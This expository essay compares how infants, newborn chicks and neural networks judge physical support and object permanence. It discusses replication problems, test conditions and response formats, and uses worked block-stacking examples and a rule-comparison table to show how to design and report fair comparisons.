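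One of her examples shows why the infant results in a comparison need checking too. A 2007 study found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only after being helped, and found that infants tended to choose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group replied with new experiments, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Infants may not have this preference, so a machine's failure to match the 2007 result would not necessarily show that it differs from them. Most of the evidence on when infants learn each rule about support comes from one group of researchers, so a large replication of that work would be valuable too.

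### Should a machine have to cope with unmatched conditions?

Someone who wants a robot to stack crates has reason to object to removing obstacles from a test. The robot cannot choose its lighting or camera angle, and a falling crate does the same damage whether the robot lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. On this view, a test should include awkward conditions, and failures under them should count whatever their cause. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* applies a similar standard when it treats near-perfect scores on the training tasks as insufficient and tests whether the models can handle related tasks and real photographs. Mitchell adds that a model's benchmark score rarely predicts what it can do in the real world, and a score from a test with every obstacle removed might be an even worse predictor.

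The objection is right about any machine that people have to rely on, and Firestone treats building such machines as a separate goal from comparing them with people. But a failure in awkward conditions does not show which part of the task went wrong. By the same standard, two-year-olds who search for a toy where its shelf used to be would have no expectations about support, although their looking suggests that they do.

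Firestone's approach has a harder problem, because researchers can remove so many obstacles that they end up doing the task for the subject. The classifiers that predict stability from a model's internal activity may have done the task for the model. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". The definition is useful because it excludes lucky and memorised answers, but it doesn't specify which conditions are appropriate.

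For towers, a reasonable limit is that the help must not contain information about which towers fall. A larger picture, a slower film or a choice between two buttons would be acceptable, but a written description that calls the top block unstable would not.

### What changes when a test moves from one subject to another?

A live event, a photograph, a computer-generated picture and a written description of the same box provide different information. Bird and Emery's rooks saw only photographs, whereas most of the infants saw live events. The style of a picture can also matter. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, newly hatched chicks learned to recognise virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Failure on a drawing or a plain computer picture may therefore be poor evidence of what a subject would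 do with a real block.

Presenting the task as text changes it even more. People see the ARC puzzles as grids of coloured squares, but the language models that did well on them by 2025 received rows of digits, with 1 for blue and 2 for red. Mitchell describes one model that looked for a pattern in the digits' numerical values, which people looking at the colours could not have seen. A written list of block positions would likewise turn a tower into an arithmetic problem. A model given block centres at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 can calculate where the load falls, while a person glancing at the tower has to estimate it.

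The form of the response can also hide knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare this problem in language models with the long debate about what young children know. Some small models assigned sentences probabilities that reflected grammar, but did poorly when asked to judge grammar explicitly. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also cites evidence that asking a model a question is not the same as measuring its probabilities. An infant's looking time is therefore easier to compare with a network's surprise score than with a chatbot's written answer. The written answer is better compared with what an adult or older child says about the same picture.

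Subjects also bring different experience to a test, and even a little experience can change the result. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that 4.5-month-olds no longer find impossible support unusual once they have seen that a hidden hand is holding the object up. A vision-language model may have learned from physics textbooks, and perhaps from Lerer's photographs, which researchers have used since 2016. But people may get instructions and practice trials while models get no examples, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

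Finally, infant researchers usually test whether a group's average difference in looking time is reliably above zero, while AI researchers usually report the percentage of correct answers. Kunin and colleagues found that infants looked longer at unexpected events by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If that figure is based on the spread of individual infants' differences, and those differences follow a bell curve, about 61% of infants would look longer at the unexpected event. A network that ranked 61% of film pairs correctly would seem only slightly better than guessing.

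Conversely, suppose a network correctly judges 54% of 10,000 pictures, half of which show stable towers. Chance alone would typically move the score by about half a percentage point from 50%, so the network is clearly doing better than guessing. It has passed by the infant researchers' standard, though few people would say it understands towers. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting both the size of an effect and how certain it is.

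*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes scoring how closely a model matches people in accuracy, error patterns and response times. A model loses points for being either more or less accurate than people, which makes sense only if the aim is to explain human judgment rather than, say, to stack crates. Error patterns are probably the most useful of the three measures for towers, but the framework records only whether a model makes typical human errors on each test. Comparing errors tower by tower would reveal more. Response times are harder to interpret, because a network's speed depends partly on the computer that runs it.

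### Raising chicks and networks in the same world

Researchers cannot control everything an infant sees from birth, but they can control what a chick sees from hatching, and chicks can walk on their first day. In experiments led by Justin Wood and Samantha Wood at Indiana University, chicks hatch in darkness and live in chambers where screens show them a virtual object. According to *Computational origins of shape perception*, the chambers contain no solid objects, and the researchers feed the chicks grain because it does not keep a fixed shape. Newly hatched chicks imprint on an object they see early on, meaning that they become attached to it and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore use a chick's position to test whether it recognizes the object.

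In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks have to learn that hidden objects still exist. Eight chicks first spent four days with a virtual object that never went out of sight. In the test, the object moved behind one of two virtual screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen. In a harder version, one screen moved in front of the object and carried it back to the side, and seven of the eight still succeeded.

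Another eight chicks watched an object go behind a screen thousands of times. For four of them, it always came back from behind the same screen, and for the other four, from behind the opposite screen. The second pattern was just as predictable but impossible for an object that moves along a continuous path. When the object then stayed hidden, all eight chicks waited near the screen it had gone behind, including the four that had never seen it reappear there.

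Wood and colleagues conclude that the expectation develops before hatching and can persist despite contrary evidence. However, a chick that just goes to where it last saw the object would make the same choice. The harder version of the first experiment counts against that explanation, but the researchers did not repeat that version with the chicks from the impossible world. Experience also matters sometimes, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about are worse at finding hidden ones.

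The method lets researchers separate what an animal has seen from what it expects, which they usually can't do with infants. They could use it on networks too. A network that learned only which event usually follows another would presumably predict that the object is behind the opposite screen. If it predicted the original screen instead, it would have the same bias as the chicks.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave networks almost the same visual experience as chicks. They used results from 35 chicks that had each spent a week with one virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks could choose between that object and an unfamiliar one, and they recognised theirs from 11 new ranges of viewpoints. The researchers built a copy of the chicks' chamber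 in a video game engine and moved a simulated animal through it. They recorded 10,000 pictures from the animal's viewpoint for each of the four conditions in which the chicks were raised, and trained the networks on those pictures alone.

The networks learned to recognise the object too. Those that used the order in which the pictures appeared also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. This weakens the common complaint that networks need far more data than animals do. Pandey and colleagues point out that an animal that moves around sees even a single object from many different viewpoints.

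The match was still incomplete. The pictures did not reproduce what any particular chick saw, and they left out the chick's own wings and feet. The responses differed even more. A chick had to walk to the right object and received no labels, while the researchers tested each network by training a classifier on its features with labelled examples of the test pictures.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) made the responses of chicks and machines more similar by placing artificial chicks in the virtual chamber, where they had to move towards the object. Only some of them imprinted, even though earlier work with classifiers had shown that similar networks could learn to recognise objects in these surroundings. A network can therefore seem to match a chick when its features are tested with a classifier, but fail to match it when the network has to act.

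None of these experiments tests expectations about physical support. Researchers could raise chicks in a virtual world where boxes stay in midair, then test whether the chicks still look for a hidden box on the ground. Fully controlling the chicks' relevant experience would be harder than in experiments on hidden objects, because a chick feels its own weight and can see grain fall.

### Four rules that a test should separate

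Two subjects can get the same score by different rules, even when they see the same pictures and respond in the same way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an argument by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that this happens in research on vision. Because networks classify pictures about as accurately as people, many researchers suppose that the networks do it in a similar way. Bowers and colleagues call for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

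A severe test of support needs objects for which plausible rules predict different outcomes. Three such rules come from the infant research: an object stays up if it touches the platform at all, if at least half its base is on the platform, or if at least half of the whole object is over the platform. The correct rule is that its centre of mass must be over the platform.

An L-shaped block can distinguish between the two middle rules. Suppose it has a bar 10 units long and 2 high, with a column 4 wide and 6 high on the bar's right end. The bar has an area of 20 and its centre is 5 units from the left. The column has an area of 24 and its centre is 8 units from the left. The centre of mass is therefore (20 × 5 + 24 × 8) / 44 = 6.64 units from the left.

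If the platform supports the left 60% of the base, the platform ends at 6 and the block falls. Only 12 of the block's 44 units of area (27%) are over the platform. If the platform supports only the right 40% of the base, 32 of the 44 units (73%) are over it and the block stays up.

The table adds a box with 15% of its base on a platform, and the two stacks described at the start. From bottom to top, the staircase has blocks at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the counterweighted stack has them at 0, 0.6 and 0.2. For the stacks, the first three rules compare each block only with the one beneath it, while the last includes all the blocks above each level.

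| Object | What happens | Any contact | Half the base | Half the object | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 15% of base supported | Falls | Stays | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| L-shaped block, left 60% supported | Falls | Stays | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| L-shaped block, right 40% supported | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Staircase of three blocks | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |
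| Counterweighted stack | Stays | Stays | Falls | Falls | Stays |

The half-the-object rule gives the wrong answer for both stacks but the right answer for all three single blocks, so the single blocks cannot distinguish it from the centre-of-mass rule.

Total scores would be a poor guide to which rule a subject used. The any-contact rule gets two of the five cases right and the half-the-base rule only one, although infants learn the half-the-base rule later. The half-the-object rule gets three right, and so does always answering "it will fall". But the half-the-object rule fails on the two stacks, while always predicting a fall fails on the L-shaped block resting on its right 40% and the counterweighted stack.

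The L-shaped block would also make a good looking-time test. Baillargeon's displays always supported half of the base, so an infant who considered only the base would look equally at both. A new test could support the left 60% of the base in one display and the right 40% in the other, with the block staying up in both. An infant who considers only the base should look longer at the 40% display, while one who considers the whole block should look longer at the 60% display. Researchers would not have to interpret equal looking as evidence of the simpler rule.

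Unlike the infant displays, the stacks require the subject to treat everything above a level as one load. A subject that applies the half-the-object rule to this combined load will judge both stacks correctly. In the staircase, 60% of the middle block and 20% of the top block are over the bottom one, an average of 40%, so the upper two should fall. In the counterweighted stack, 40% of the middle block and 80% of the top block are over the bottom one, an average of 60%, so the upper two should stay.

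A subject who passes on both stacks therefore takes the combined load into account but may not use the centre of mass. The box with a long foot described earlier can show whether the subject does, because it stays up with only three sevenths of its area over the platform.

### What should a report of a comparison state?

Researchers should first state whether they are comparing what two subjects know or how well each would do a particular job. If they are comparing knowledge, they should explain how they matched or allowed for the subjects' limits. If they are comparing performance on a job, they should explain why the test conditions resemble that job.

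Readers also need to know exactly what each subject saw, including whether it was a live event, a still picture, a film or text, and how many frames of a film a model received. The report should describe how the subject could respond and what instructions, practice or training it had. For a model, the report should also give the exact version, the wording of the question, how the researchers treated unreadable answers and whether the test pictures could have been in the model's training data. For people, it should include who took part, what they were paid and how long they had. For infants and animals, it should include how many the researchers left out and why.

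Scores mean little without the number of trials, the margin of error and the score a subject would get by always giving the same answer. If researchers chose a setting because it gave the best result, they should say so and retest it on new material. They should also publish the answers for each tower, so others can check whether two subjects with the same score made the same mistakes.

The report should name the simpler rules that would have produced the same answers. These include the half-the-base rule if the test uses only uniform rectangular boxes on a platform, and the half-the-object rule if it adds the L-shaped block. Neither test can show whether a subject would notice that a staircase of blocks is about to fall.
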